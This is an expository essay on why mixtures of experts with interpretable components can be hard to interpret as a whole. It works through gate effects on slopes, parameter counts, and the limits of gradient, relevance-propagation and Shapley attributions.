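# When interpretable parts make a model that is hard to interpret

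## What it means to interpret a model and to interpret its parts

Interpretability is the study of what trained machine-learning models have learned and why they produce their outputs. Even when a model consists entirely of formulas that anyone can read, people may be unable to predict what it will do with the next input.

Such a study is needed because of how people make these models. They write a training procedure, which sets the model's internal numbers, its parameters, from data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. To find out what it has learned, people have to examine the trained model, and they usually do so through its components, the parts that a person can examine separately. The "Circuits" research programme, which Chris Olah and colleagues set out in 2020, treated neural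 networks as compositions of interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms. Researchers who do such work hope to understand the learned function, meaning the mapping from inputs to outputs that the trained model computes, by understanding the model's components, and sometimes they succeed.

### Linear models, trees and gates

A linear model multiplies each input by a number, called a weight or coefficient, then adds the results and a constant. *Peirce in the Machine* (Rushing, 2024) gives the example of predicting blood pressure from body mass index. The prediction is θ₀ + θ₁ × BMI, and training finds the values of θ₀ and θ₁ that minimize the squared errors on past patients.

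A decision tree is a flow chart of tests. One starts at the top, checks a condition (is the patient's diastolic blood pressure over 150?), follows the branch for the answer, and continues until reaching an end point, or leaf, which holds the prediction. Each input follows exactly one path.

Models like these can serve as components of something larger, and a common way to join them is a weighted sum: run every component on the input, multiply each output by a mixing weight, and add. With components f₁ to fₙ this gives

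g(x) = w₁f₁(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x).

In an ensemble, the mixing weights may depend on the training data, but they are the same for every input x. An average of ten trees, for example, gives each tree a weight of one tenth.

A mixture of experts has input-dependent weights instead. Its components go by the name of experts, and a further component, the gate, computes a fresh set of weights from each input:

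h(x) = G₁(x)f₁(x) + … + Gₙ(x)fₙ(x).

The weights are typically probabilities. If the gate puts all the weight on one expert for each input, it in effect divides the input space into regions, and the mixture applies a single expert in each. Rushing compares this to a patient who picks a doctor according to the symptoms, but concedes that the comparison does not hold during training, because the experts and the gate learn at the same time, whereas a patient chooses among doctors who are already trained.

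On paper the change from wᵢ to Gᵢ(x) looks minor. *CoCoAFusE* (2025), which proposes an extension of such mixtures, describes the design as a way to shift complexity from the experts onto the gate, because each expert now has an easier sub-problem. The complexity has moved, though, and a reader may meet it again in the gate. In *Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (2022), a design in which the experts are readable models, the gate can be either another readable model or a deep neural network. (Two straight lines and a gate are already enough to show the effect by hand, as the next section does.)

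### Running the whole and reading the pieces

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers kept declaring models interpretable without saying what they meant, and pulled several meanings apart. Simulatability is a property of the entire model. A model has it if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Decomposability is a property of the pieces: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. (Lipton's remaining kind of transparency concerns the training algorithm and not the finished model.)

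Lipton admits that "reasonable" is vague, but human limits mean that its possible meanings differ by only a few orders of magnitude. At one multiplication per second, a person would need more than thirty years to do a billion multiplications.

So a model isn't simulatable just because it belongs to a particular family. On Lipton's account, a deep decision tree, an unwieldy list of rules or a linear model with a great many inputs may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A model can remain decomposable even when it is this large. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, consider a regression with 10,000 features. Each coefficient can still be read as the change in output per unit of input. But someone must also explain how the 10,000 readings combine, and from the correct answer, that they add up, most audiences learn only that the model is linear. Merry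 and colleagues allow that sorting the features into meaningful groups, such as demographics, laboratory values and medications, might solve this problem. But automatically generated features may not fall into such groups.

A reader of the huge linear model can still see immediately how any one feature affects the output. Raising feature i by one unit, with everything else left alone, changes the output by βᵢ, whatever the other 9,999 values are. But the reader lacks an overall picture of the model and can't calculate its output without doing a very long sum.

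To interpret even a single coefficient in a linear model, a reader must know which other inputs the model has. *Scope of Interpretability*, a chapter section from an earlier edition of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describes a house-price model whose inputs include floor area and number of rooms. The weight on rooms may be negative, because it compares homes of equal area and buyers may prefer a few large rooms to many small ones. In a medical example from Lipton, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

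Lipton also separates the size of a model from the length of one computation through it. In a linear model without zero coefficients, the two grow together because every prediction uses every coefficient. By contrast, a full decision tree with twenty levels of yes-or-no tests has 1,048,576 leaves, but any one input passes through only twenty tests. A person could check one prediction without being able to contemplate the whole tree. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability has two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the length of the computation.

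In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) measured the length of a model's computation by counting the elementary operations it performs on a given input. In one example tree, the count was 17 for an input that stopped at depth 5 and 32 for one that reached depth 10. They then had 1,000 people work through three small models on worksheets: a decision tree, a neural network, and a logistic regression, which converts a linear model's total into a number between 0 and 1. Of the 930 participants whose answers they kept, 717 got the tree's yes-or-no output right, 592 the logistic regression's and 556 the neural network's. Guessing would have produced about 465 correct answers for each model.

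For the more informative follow-up question, participants had to say what the model would output after a small change to the input, with their earlier working in view but no blanks for redoing it. Accuracy on the tree stayed the same (719), but on the neural network it fell to 499, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The worksheets for the network and the logistic regression looked much alike, which may be why the difference between those two on the first task was not significant. The data were synthetic and the models tiny, but the network results still show that many people executed the network correctly without learning how it would respond to a small change in input.

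Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, arrange simulatability and decomposability as nested classes, in which every simulatable model is also decomposable, but a decomposable model is simulatable only if it is self-contained enough for a person to reason about as a whole. The second claim seems right, and the 10,000-term regression illustrates it. The first is doubtful on Lipton's wording, because Slack's participants simulated models whose inputs had names like a, b and c and no intuitive meaning. It is safer to treat the two as separate properties, neither of which guarantees the other.

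*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) uses "simulatable" in a different sense, for a model whose behaviour on new inputs a person can predict by whatever means. In its forward test, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In its counterfactual test, the person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output after a given change to the input. This sense is closer to the opening puzzle, and a model can have readable coefficients without being simulatable in this way. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reports a study in which participants could edit texts, watch a model's predictions change and see explanations of them. One of the models was a linear bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. Participants then predicted outputs on unseen texts slightly better than random guessing, and the explanations gave no detectable improvement for the linear model or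 the others.

### One prediction or all of them

A global explanation accounts for a model's behaviour over all its inputs. A local explanation covers one prediction, or the behaviour near one input. Usage varies between these two local senses. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines local interpretability as understanding the reasons for a specific decision, whereas Slack and colleagues also include small deviations from the input. The neural-network result above shows how much difference including those deviations can make.

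Local accounts are often easier to find than global ones. *Scope of Interpretability* gives the example of apartment prices, which may depend on size in a complicated way overall, but between 90 and 110 square meters the relation could well be close to a straight line. The slope of that line may be of no use at 40 square meters. Lipton makes a similar point about saliency maps, which mark the pixels to which an image classifier's output is most sensitive. Moving one pixel may produce a very different map. A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so a local account of them is also a global one.

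The distinction between local and global explanations is not the same as the distinction between parts and wholes. A single coefficient of a linear model is a small part, but it describes how the prediction changes with a feature for every input. The tests that an input passes in a decision tree completely explain one prediction but give no information about most of the other leaves. *Methods Overview*, from the current edition of Molnar's textbook, accordingly sorts models into those that are interpretable entirely, those with interpretable parts, and those with interpretable predictions. It would reserve the first label for very short trees and very sparse linear models, if for anything. *CoCoAFusE* credits mixtures of experts with preserving explainability, but this explicitly refers to local explainability, in that each prediction is a gated combination of simple decisions. That is useful,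 but it doesn't explain what the mixture does across its inputs.

### Who is reading, and why

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explainability only relative to an audience, and Merry and colleagues add a language and a purpose. The *Survey* also adds the time available, and notes that domain experts may prefer a larger, more sophisticated model to a smaller one. In an example from Slack and colleagues, a defense attorney may want to verify that software calculated a client's risk score correctly and to argue about how a slightly different record would have changed it. The attorney needs to understand only one path through the model and its surroundings. A regulator who wants to know whether the same software ever penalizes a group of people is asking about every path.

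Once someone has fixed the reader, the task and the time allowed, success can be measured, as in Slack's experiment. Interpretability therefore need not be a matter of taste. Lipton concluded that a claim about interpretability means little without a specific definition.

### One function, many ways of writing it

So far, "the model" has meant both the learned function and a representation of it, which is a particular way of writing the function as parts and connections. A function has many representations, and some can be far easier to read than others.

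Take relu(x), the larger of x and 0, a building block of many neural networks. Its graph is flat for negative x, bends at zero and then rises. Now consider

relu(x) − relu(−x).

The expression max(0, x) − max(0, −x) always equals x. At x = 3 it is 3 − 0 = 3, and at x = −2 it is 0 − 2 = −2. Each term has a bend at zero, but their difference is a straight line, so an accurate description of each term would include a bend that the whole function doesn't have. The whole can therefore be simpler than its parts as well as more complicated. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses this identity to build networks of any depth that return their input unchanged. For a single number and a hundred hidden layers, the construction needs 202 nonzero weights.

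Translation also works between whole families of models. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network can be rewritten as a regression tree, with a linear model at each leaf, that gives exactly the same output on every input. Finding and storing all the regions into which the network divides its inputs is laborious. Still, the theorem rules out any simple claim that trees are interpretable functions and networks are not, since the two can be the same function. The difference in interpretability must lie in the size and shape of the written-out version.

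Two other results make it risky to infer a network's function from the parts of one representation. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer and tabulated how similar the internal activity is for each pair of inputs. Networks that compute exactly the same function can have nearly uncorrelated tables, and networks that compute different functions can have highly correlated ones. The first can happen because adding a hidden neuron whose outgoing weight is zero changes the internal activity but not the output. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks on Boolean functions so that they could enumerate every candidate explanation. Several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and several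 different algorithms matched the same network under the field's own causal tests.

Understanding each part perfectly also doesn't tell a reader how the parts combine. Merry and colleagues imagine a model in which one part computes a risk factor from age and another computes one from blood pressure. A reader may understand both and still not know whether the model adds them or multiplies them, in which case the effect of age depends on the patient's blood pressure. "Composition itself requires explanation," they write, and there are formal theories of what such an explanation must contain. Fixed mixing weights combine the parts in the same way for every input, but a gate's weights depend on the input, so a reader has to understand the gate as well as the experts. When does the readability of the components carry over to the function they jointly compute, and why do input-dependent weights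 so often prevent it?

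## Two linear models and a gate: how simple parts make a complicated whole

Two straight lines that both slope upward, joined by a gate with a one-line formula, can make a function that slopes downward. In the mixture formula, written here as F(x) = Σ wₖ(x)fₖ(x) with Σ for a sum over the experts, the gate's weights wₖ(x) are never negative and add up to 1 at every input. Most gates produce such weights with the softmax function. The gate computes a score sₖ(x) for each expert, raises e to the power of each score, and divides by the total:

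wₖ(x) = exp(sₖ(x)) / [exp(s₁(x)) + … + exp(sₙ(x))].

With two experts, this simplifies to w₁(x) = σ(s₁(x) − s₂(x)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at z = 0.

### Where the design came from

Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) gave the design its familiar form in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. They wanted to avoid interference, which occurs when one network learns several subtasks and the weight changes for one upset the others. Earlier gated systems had compared the correct answer with a blend of the experts' outputs, so each expert learned to cancel the error left by the others, and many experts took part in every case. Jacobs and colleagues changed the error function so that each expert had to produce the whole answer, and the gate's weights became the probabilities of choosing each expert. Training then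 tended to assign a single expert to each case. This matters for interpretation because an expert that only cancels the others' errors means little by itself.

Their test was to tell four vowels apart, using two acoustic measurements per recording from 75 speakers. Each expert could draw only one straight decision line. The mixtures classified 90% of the test cases correctly, the same as conventional networks, after about half as many passes through the training data. In every run with four or eight experts, all but two or three ended up with weights of effectively zero. Even in this tiny model, the boundary between one pair of vowels consisted of the left part of one expert's line and the right part of another's, so finding it requires knowing where the gate switches between them.

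In *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (1993; journal version 1994), Jordan and Jacobs arranged gates in a tree and built both the gates and the experts from linear formulas. They noted that the total output is still nonlinear because the weights and the experts' outputs both depend on the input x.

The reason to accept this complexity is accuracy. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses two experts that are each good on one half of the inputs and poor on the other. Suppose the square root of each expert's total squared error is 0.1 on its good half and 1 on its bad half. By the paper's formulas, a gate that always picks the right expert has a squared error of 0.02, while no fixed average of the two experts can get below about 0.20.

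### Fixed weights do no harm

Take the experts f₁(x) = x + 10 and f₂(x) = x, with fixed weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The average is 0.3(x + 10) + 0.7x = x + 3, another straight line. In general, if expert k is aₖx + bₖ, then

Σ wₖ(aₖx + bₖ) = (Σ wₖaₖ)x + Σ wₖbₖ,

and the same works coefficient by coefficient when there are many features. Someone who receives a thousand linear regressions and a thousand fixed weights can work out one regression, keep it, and throw the rest away. (Yes-or-no votes from linear classifiers are different, because each classifier rounds its output before the averaging.)

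The merged model is then as readable as any other linear model of its size, which may not be very readable. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to guess what a linear model would predict for New York apartments. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but the model used either two features or eight, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients guessed best. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, people who saw all eight coefficients guessed worse than even those who saw none.

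### The part of the slope that belongs to no expert

Now let the weights vary with x. By the product rule, the slope of wₖfₖ is wₖfₖ′ + wₖ′fₖ, so

F′(x) = Σ wₖ(x)fₖ′(x) + Σ wₖ′(x)fₖ(x).

The first sum is what a reader of the experts would expect, an average of their slopes using the current weights. The second sum comes from the gate moving weight between experts as x changes, and it isn't part of any expert's slope. Since the weights always sum to 1, their slopes sum to 0, and with two experts the second sum becomes

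w₁′(x)[f₁(x) − f₂(x)],

the speed at which weight moves to the first expert times the gap between the two outputs. Any constant in an expert's formula drops out of that expert's own slope but comes back here. (Attribution methods, which divide a prediction among its inputs, differ in what they do with this term.)

Keep the same two experts, x + 10 and x, and let the weight on the first be σ(5 − x). The mixture simplifies to F(x) = x + 10σ(5 − x), which anyone can evaluate with a pocket calculator:

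| x | Weight on f₁ | f₁(x) | f₂(x) | F(x) | Slope of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.993 | 10 | 0 | 9.93 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.953 | 12 | 2 | 11.53 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.731 | 14 | 4 | 11.31 | −0.97 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 15 | 5 | 10.00 | −1.50 |
| 6 | 0.269 | 16 | 6 | 8.69 | −0.97 |
| 8 | 0.047 | 18 | 8 | 8.47 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 20 | 10 | 10.07 | 0.93 |

Both experts have a slope of +1 everywhere, but the mixture's output drops from 11.31 at x = 4 to 8.69 at x = 6, and its slope at x = 5 is 1 − 10 × ¼ = −1.5. Moving from 4 to 6 adds 2 to each expert's output, but it also shifts 46 percentage points of weight from the higher expert to the one 10 units below it, which lowers the mixture's output by about 4.6. The output falls throughout the range from x ≈ 2.94 to x ≈ 7.06, so someone who understood both experts perfectly and concluded that raising x raises the prediction would have the wrong sign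 there.

The gate's effect on the mixture's slope depends on the gap between the experts, c, and the steepness of the gate, s, where the first expert's weight is σ(s(5 − x)). At x = 5 the slope is 1 − cs/4. With s = 1, a gap of 4 makes the mixture flat at that point, and a larger gap makes the slope negative. With a gap of 10, the slope is −1.5, but it becomes +3.5 if the gate runs the other way, with weight σ(x − 5) on the first expert. The experts are the same in both cases, so studying them alone can't determine the mixture's slope.

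Jordan and Jacobs interpret a gate's weights as the probabilities that a case comes from each underlying process. On that interpretation, the example is related to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the pooled data. Each process's output rises with x, but cases with higher x come more often from the process with the lower output.

### Engineers ran into it first

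Control engineers also build models by blending simple ones. Each local model is linear and describes how a system changes near one operating condition, such as a particular airspeed. The supposed attraction is that the local models give insight into the whole. Shorten, Murray-Smith and colleagues (1998), in *On the interpretation of local models in blended multiple model structures*, showed that this is true in fewer places than engineers had assumed. If the blend describes the full system, a local model gives the right local slopes only where its weight is close to 1 and hardly changing, unless the neighbouring models are identical to it. The table above shows why both conditions matter. At x = 2, the first expert already has 95% of the weight and the output is within half a unit of that expert's, but the slope is 0.55 where the expert's is 1.

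Shorten and colleagues give the example of a helicopter, with local models measured at one-knot intervals from hover to ten knots. Simple interpolation between these models gave sensible behaviour at intermediate speeds. When they instead treated the blend as the full system and included the slopes of the weights, the results no longer matched the local models, even at the speeds where the measurements were taken. How to interpret a local model therefore depends on how it was obtained. A model fitted to small disturbances around one speed already contains the complete local slope, so adding the weights' slopes counts some of it twice.

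In another example, six local models together gave a very good description of how electrically stimulated rabbit muscle produces force. The fourth was unstable, meaning its output would grow without limit if it ran alone. Shorten and colleagues replaced it with a stable version, refitted its constant term, and got almost the same performance on the original kind of data, where no local model stayed active for long. Then they tried steady stimulation at 37 pulses a second, which kept the fourth model active. The original mixture's output drifted away, but the altered mixture's did not. The original data had therefore constrained the mixture's overall behaviour quite well while hardly constraining whether the fourth model was stable.

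Leith and Leithead, in *Analytic Framework for Blended Multiple Model Systems Using Linear Local Models*, worked out the same product-rule expansion more generally and concluded that, where weights change quickly, the behaviour of the whole may be "only weakly related" to that of the local models. When a designer uses only a few local models to cover a large range, the blending regions make up most of that range, so this is hard to dismiss as a boundary effect. They set aside designs in which each local model has a broad territory and blending happens only in narrow strips between territories, which confines the problem to those strips.

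### Hard gates, linear gates and neural gates

The mixture is easy to understand at either extreme of the steepness s, and most of the difficulty lies in between. At s = 0 the weights are one half everywhere and the mixture is the line x + 5. As s grows, the reversal becomes steeper but narrower. At s = 10 the slope at the midpoint is −24, and the mixture falls only between about 4.54 and 5.46. In the limit the gate is hard, and the function is x + 10 below 5 and x above it, with a drop of 10 at the boundary.

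A hard gate turns the mixture into a list of cases. To simulate it, a person finds the case that applies and runs a single expert, whose slopes are correct everywhere inside its region. The person must still learn where the boundaries are and how far the output jumps at each one. Brüggenjürgen, Schaaf and colleagues (2022) chose this design in *Mixture of Decision Trees for Interpretable Machine Learning* because they considered a combination of several trees too hard for people to follow. Their gate blends the trees during training but picks the single highest-scoring tree at prediction time. They also offer a gate that uses only two features, so that a user can see all the regions on one plot.

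On a dataset of steel-plate defects, three such trees with at most 21 nodes between them reached about 68% accuracy on the training data, while a single tree needed 39 nodes to do as well. Restricting the features to two reduced accuracy only slightly on most of the eight datasets and improved it on a couple, but on a car-quality dataset it lowered test accuracy from 88% to 78%. Brüggenjürgen and colleagues acknowledge that points close to a border are easy to misplace when reading the plot. They also left it to future studies to test whether people understand these mixtures better than ordinary trees, so the case for the design is based on its structure and accuracy.

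With a soft gate, every expert contributes to every prediction. The gate may still be a set of linear formulas. *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chatterjee, Dey and Bose, 2026) allows different kinds of experts (trees, linear classifiers and models with curved boundaries) but keeps a linear softmax gate. Such a gate is partly readable because, for any two experts, the logarithm of the ratio of their weights is a linear function of the features. A coefficient in that function shows which weight grows relative to the other as a feature increases, but not whether either weight rises or falls. With three or more experts, one expert's weight can rise and then fall as a single feature increases, because it first takes weight from a second expert and later loses weight to a third.

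If the gate is a neural network, understanding the experts may explain almost none of the function. *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2024) rewrites a ReLU network exactly as a mixture of linear experts, one for each path through the network. The paper calls the gate hard to interpret because it contains the ReLU operations. In one small example, a single path is active for inputs from 0.5 to 1.5 and again from 2.5 to 3.5, but not in between. Since every ReLU network can be rewritten this way, linear experts alone are not enough to make a model interpretable.

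This much flexibility doesn't require a neural gate. Nguyen, Lloyd-Jones and McLachlan (2016), in *A Universal Approximation Theorem for Mixture of Experts Models*, proved that mixtures of linear experts with a linear softmax gate can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs as closely as one likes. Their proof uses only constant experts, each of which outputs the same number for every input. The main step is to show that multiplying a mixture of g constants by a mixture of m constants gives another such mixture, with gm experts. Adding two mixtures also gives another such mixture, and the result then follows from a classical theorem.

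Few components are easier to interpret than a constant. In a mixture of constants, all of the variation comes from the gate. He and colleagues compare this result with the fixed-weight case, where an average of constants is another constant.

### Counting what a reader has to hold

The theorem puts no limit on the number of experts, but with enough of them the model is no longer readable. With p features, n linear experts contain n(p + 1) numbers. A linear softmax gate adds (n − 1)(p + 1) more. It needs only n − 1 formulas because adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged. The total is (2n − 1)(p + 1), whereas a fixed average of the experts merges into a single linear model with p + 1 numbers.

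| Features | Experts | Numbers in a merged fixed average | Numbers with a linear gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 8 | 2 | 9 | 27 |
| 8 | 5 | 9 | 81 |
| 20 | 20 | 21 | 819 |

A hard gate doesn't change the total number of parameters, but it shortens each calculation. With eight features and five experts, one prediction uses 45 of the 81 parameters, because it skips four of the experts. A neural gate for the same five experts, with a single hidden layer of 64 units, would have 901 parameters, compared with 45 in the five experts combined.

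People struggle well before the bottom row. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people had trouble with eight visible coefficients, and a model with two experts and eight features already has 27 numbers. In the worksheet experiment by Slack and colleagues, participants consistently failed on the largest neural networks, which suggests a limit of around 100 operations. However, only neural networks were that large in the study, so participants may have failed because of the type of model rather than its length. A soft mixture of five experts with eight features takes 144 multiplications and additions before any exponentials. Brüggenjürgen and colleagues recommend two to five experts, citing the old estimate that working memory holds about seven items.

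Having so few experts also limits what the mixture can represent. A worst-case error bound from He and colleagues covers the case where a hard gate picks one constant at a time. With ten features, the bound is no better than that for a single constant until there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 experts, when it halves. Error on real data is usually lower than the worst case, but a mixture of a few very simple experts will be accurate only if the problem divides into a few simple regions.

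### When the gate can be ignored

If the experts are all the same function f, then F(x) = f(x) × Σ wₖ(x) = f(x), so the gate has no effect, however complicated it is. If the experts are only similar, the mixture's output differs from any one expert's by at most the largest gap between them. But if the gate is steep, the mixture's slope may differ from the experts' slopes by more than those slopes differ from each other. Similarity between the experts therefore limits the prediction more tightly than it limits the effect of changing an input.

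A gate may also be nearly constant over the inputs that somebody cares about. In the worked example, if all the inputs lie below zero, x + 10 alone approximates the model's output and slope with an error of less than 0.07 in each. No such simplification works for inputs between 3 and 7. To tell which case applies, one has to know where the data fall as well as the formulas.

The remaining favourable case is a model with few experts and a gate that fits in a sentence, such as "use the first formula for homes under 80 square meters and the second for the rest". The reader also has to learn the gate, but it is no harder to learn than one of the experts.

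### What survives the mixing

Because the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, F(x) lies between the lowest and the highest expert output at x. If every expert predicts that a loan applicant has less than a 10% risk of default, so does the mixture, and a person can verify this without examining the gate. The bound is looser when the experts' outputs are further apart. In the worked example, F(x) is only guaranteed to lie between x and x + 10, so it can still fall as x increases.

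A feature's effect is easier to interpret if the gate does not use that feature. When the feature changes, the weights stay the same, so the second sum in the slope formula is zero and the effect on F is a weighted average of the effects in the experts. If every expert's prediction rises with the feature, the mixture's does too, and if every linear expert has the same coefficient for it, so does the mixture. A designer who needs one feature's effect to stay readable can therefore keep that feature out of the gate.

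For the features that the gate does use, linearity goes, and so does monotonicity, the property of always moving in one direction as the input rises. A hard gate usually destroys continuity as well. Mixing also destroys additivity, which means that the output is a sum of separate contributions, one per feature. Take two features and let the experts be x₁ and 0, with weight σ(x₂) on the first. Then

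F(x₁, x₂) = x₁σ(x₂).

Raising x₁ by one unit adds 0.12 to the output when x₂ = −2 and 0.88 when x₂ = 2. The effect of x₁ depends on the value of x₂, which is called an interaction, and neither expert contains one. He and colleagues give a similar example with a single feature. Their experts are built from one logistic curve plus a constant. They show that two of these experts with a softmax gate can produce σ(x₁)², which no fixed average of any number of such experts can match.

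The feature x₂ in the formula above appears in neither expert. A lender could confirm that none of its experts uses an applicant's age and still have a model whose predictions depend on age, because the gate can use age.

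## What gradients, Shapley values and local linear fits say about a mixture

An auditor who wants to know whether age affects that lender's predictions would probably use standard software rather than start with the formulas. For a given prediction, the software gives each feature an attribution, a number for its share in the prediction. It also works on a single expert, which is simpler than the whole mixture, so the auditor might explain each expert separately, multiply its attributions by its current mixing weight, and add up the results. This shortcut is exact for gradients, Shapley values and local linear fits if the weights are fixed, but it can give the wrong sign if they come from a gate.

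### Gradients and the frozen gate

The gradient of a model lists its slope in each feature, ∂F/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when only feature i changes. For a mixture, the shortcut gives the weighted average of the experts' slopes, Σ wₖ ∂fₖ/∂xᵢ, and omits the effect of the gate moving weight between experts. This average is the gradient of a different model, whose gate is frozen at its current weights. In the two-line model, F(x) = x + 10σ(5 − x), the frozen gradient at x = 5 is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, while the true gradient is −1.5. For the lender, the frozen gradient for age is zero for every applicant because no expert uses age.

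Software that differentiates the whole mixture automatically accounts for the gate, so the error arises when explanations are computed one expert at a time. In *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection*, Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2026) built a malware detector that reads a program's control flow graph, a map of how execution can pass between blocks of code. A router picks two of six experts for each program. To explain a verdict, they score every connection in the graph once for each selected expert and add the scores using the router's weights. The total shows which connections the selected experts relied on. But the router uses graph summaries from all six experts, so a connection can also affect the verdict by changing the routing, and the scores leave out that effect.

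Shokouhinejad and colleagues also tried giving all six experts equal weights, which means explanations don't have to account for a gate. Accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 93.6% for the best router. Judging by the reported recall figures, the difference is two programs in a test set of 156.

In *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) studied mixtures whose experts have assigned roles, such as handling information that only the image contains. They computed gradients with respect to the attention values inside each expert, which determine how much the expert draws on each part of the input. They argue that these gradients "already capture the routing effect". The gradients do reflect the current routing weights, since a heavily weighted expert gets larger gradients. But they don't show how changing the input would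 change those weights, because the routing doesn't depend on values inside the experts.

Kim and colleagues found a further problem with explaining a mixture through its experts. Experts assigned different roles can still develop similar internal representations, and then the role names mean little. The researchers added a training penalty for this similarity and tested it on app screens, hospital records and film posters with plot summaries. Attributions became more faithful, in that masking the highest-ranked features lowered the model's score for its prediction by more than before. A mixture without assigned roles showed a similar trend.

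### Giving the gate no credit on purpose

Some researchers deliberately freeze gates. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from a network's output and passes it backward, dividing it among the inputs of each operation. Where the network multiplies a signal by a gate, the method needs a rule for dividing the credit. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) defends giving all of it to the signal. LSTMs are networks that read a sequence step by step and use gates to control what they remember. The paper argues that the gates control the flow of information and are not information themselves. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) adopts the same rule, citing earlier work in which the method performed poorly on LSTMs when gates received credit.

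*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that this rule is equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient while treating the gate as a constant. With the ordinary gradient, the attributions can fail to add up to the output. For example, if the gate and the signal both equal x, the output is x², which is 9 at x = 3, but the gradient times the input is 6 × 3 = 18. *MambaLRP* (2024), which explains a family of sequence models with input-dependent gates, removes this doubling by treating half of the product as constant.

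Either rule restores the total of 9, but they give different attributions when the gate and the signal depend on different features. If the gate is 0.5 and the signal is 6, the output is 3. The LSTM rule gives 3 to the signal and nothing to the gate, whereas the *MambaLRP* rule gives 1.5 to each. Both results add up to the output, so that requirement doesn't determine which rule to use, and the choice is partly a convention about what counts as a cause.

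### Shapley values and the linearity property

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among the members. To explain a prediction, one treats the p features as the team. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in a set S have their actual values and the rest vary as they do in some background data. Feature i then receives

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

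with the sum running over every set S that leaves out i. Equivalently, one reveals the features one at a time, records how much the average output changes when feature i appears, and averages that change over all possible orders. The attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, developed the widely used version called SHAP. For a linear model with independent features, it gives each feature its coefficient times the distance of its value from the mean.

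Shapley values have a linearity property. For any constants c₁ and c₂,

φᵢ(c₁v₁ + c₂v₂) = c₁φᵢ(v₁) + c₂φᵢ(v₂).

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) points out that one can compute the attributions of a linear ensemble from those of its members. The members must share the same background data and list of features. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes the functions y² and x and a rare record with x = 5 and y = 5. If one explains y² as a function of y alone, y gets about 22.5. If one explains y² + x, y gets only about 13.25, because either feature is enough to identify the rare record, so the two share the credit equally. The mismatch disappears if both features are on the list for both functions.

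A gate breaks the shortcut even when the lists and the data match. Take the experts x and −x, where x is 1 or −1, and a gate that selects x when z = 1 and −x when z = 0. The mixture is

F = z·x + (1 − z)(−x) = x(2z − 1).

All values of x and z are equally likely, and the two are independent. For the input x = 1, z = 1, the average outputs are:

| Features revealed | Mixture | Selected expert alone |
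|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| z = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the mixture, the first feature in the order leaves the average at 0, and the second raises it to 1. Each feature comes second in half the orders, so the Shapley values are ½ for x and ½ for z. The selected expert's own Shapley values are 1 for x and 0 for z. The other expert has a weight of zero here, so the shortcut also gives 1 for x and 0 for z, even though changing z to 0 would change the output from 1 to −1.

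The linearity property requires constant weights. But computing v(S) means averaging over the hidden features, and when z is hidden, the gate switches between the experts within that average, so the weight can't be factored out. We can still add up the attributions of the products wₖfₖ. For zx they are ¾ for x and ¼ for z, and for (1 − z)(−x) they are −¼ and ¼, so the totals are ½ and ½, as they should be. This method is correct, but it no longer uses explanations of the experts alone, and an expert with zero weight on this input has contributed to both totals.

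Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, consider this a defect of Shapley values. Their example model outputs x₁ + x₂ when x₆ is at most zero and x₃ + x₄ otherwise. With independent features spread evenly from −1 to 1, and an input that selects x₁ + x₂, the Shapley formula gives x₁ an attribution of ¾x₁ and x₃ an attribution of ¼x₃, even though changing x₃ slightly would not affect this prediction. x₃ receives an attribution because the formula also averages over cases in which x₆ selects the other expert. They prove a general version of this result for models that apply a different linear formula in each of several box-shaped regions.

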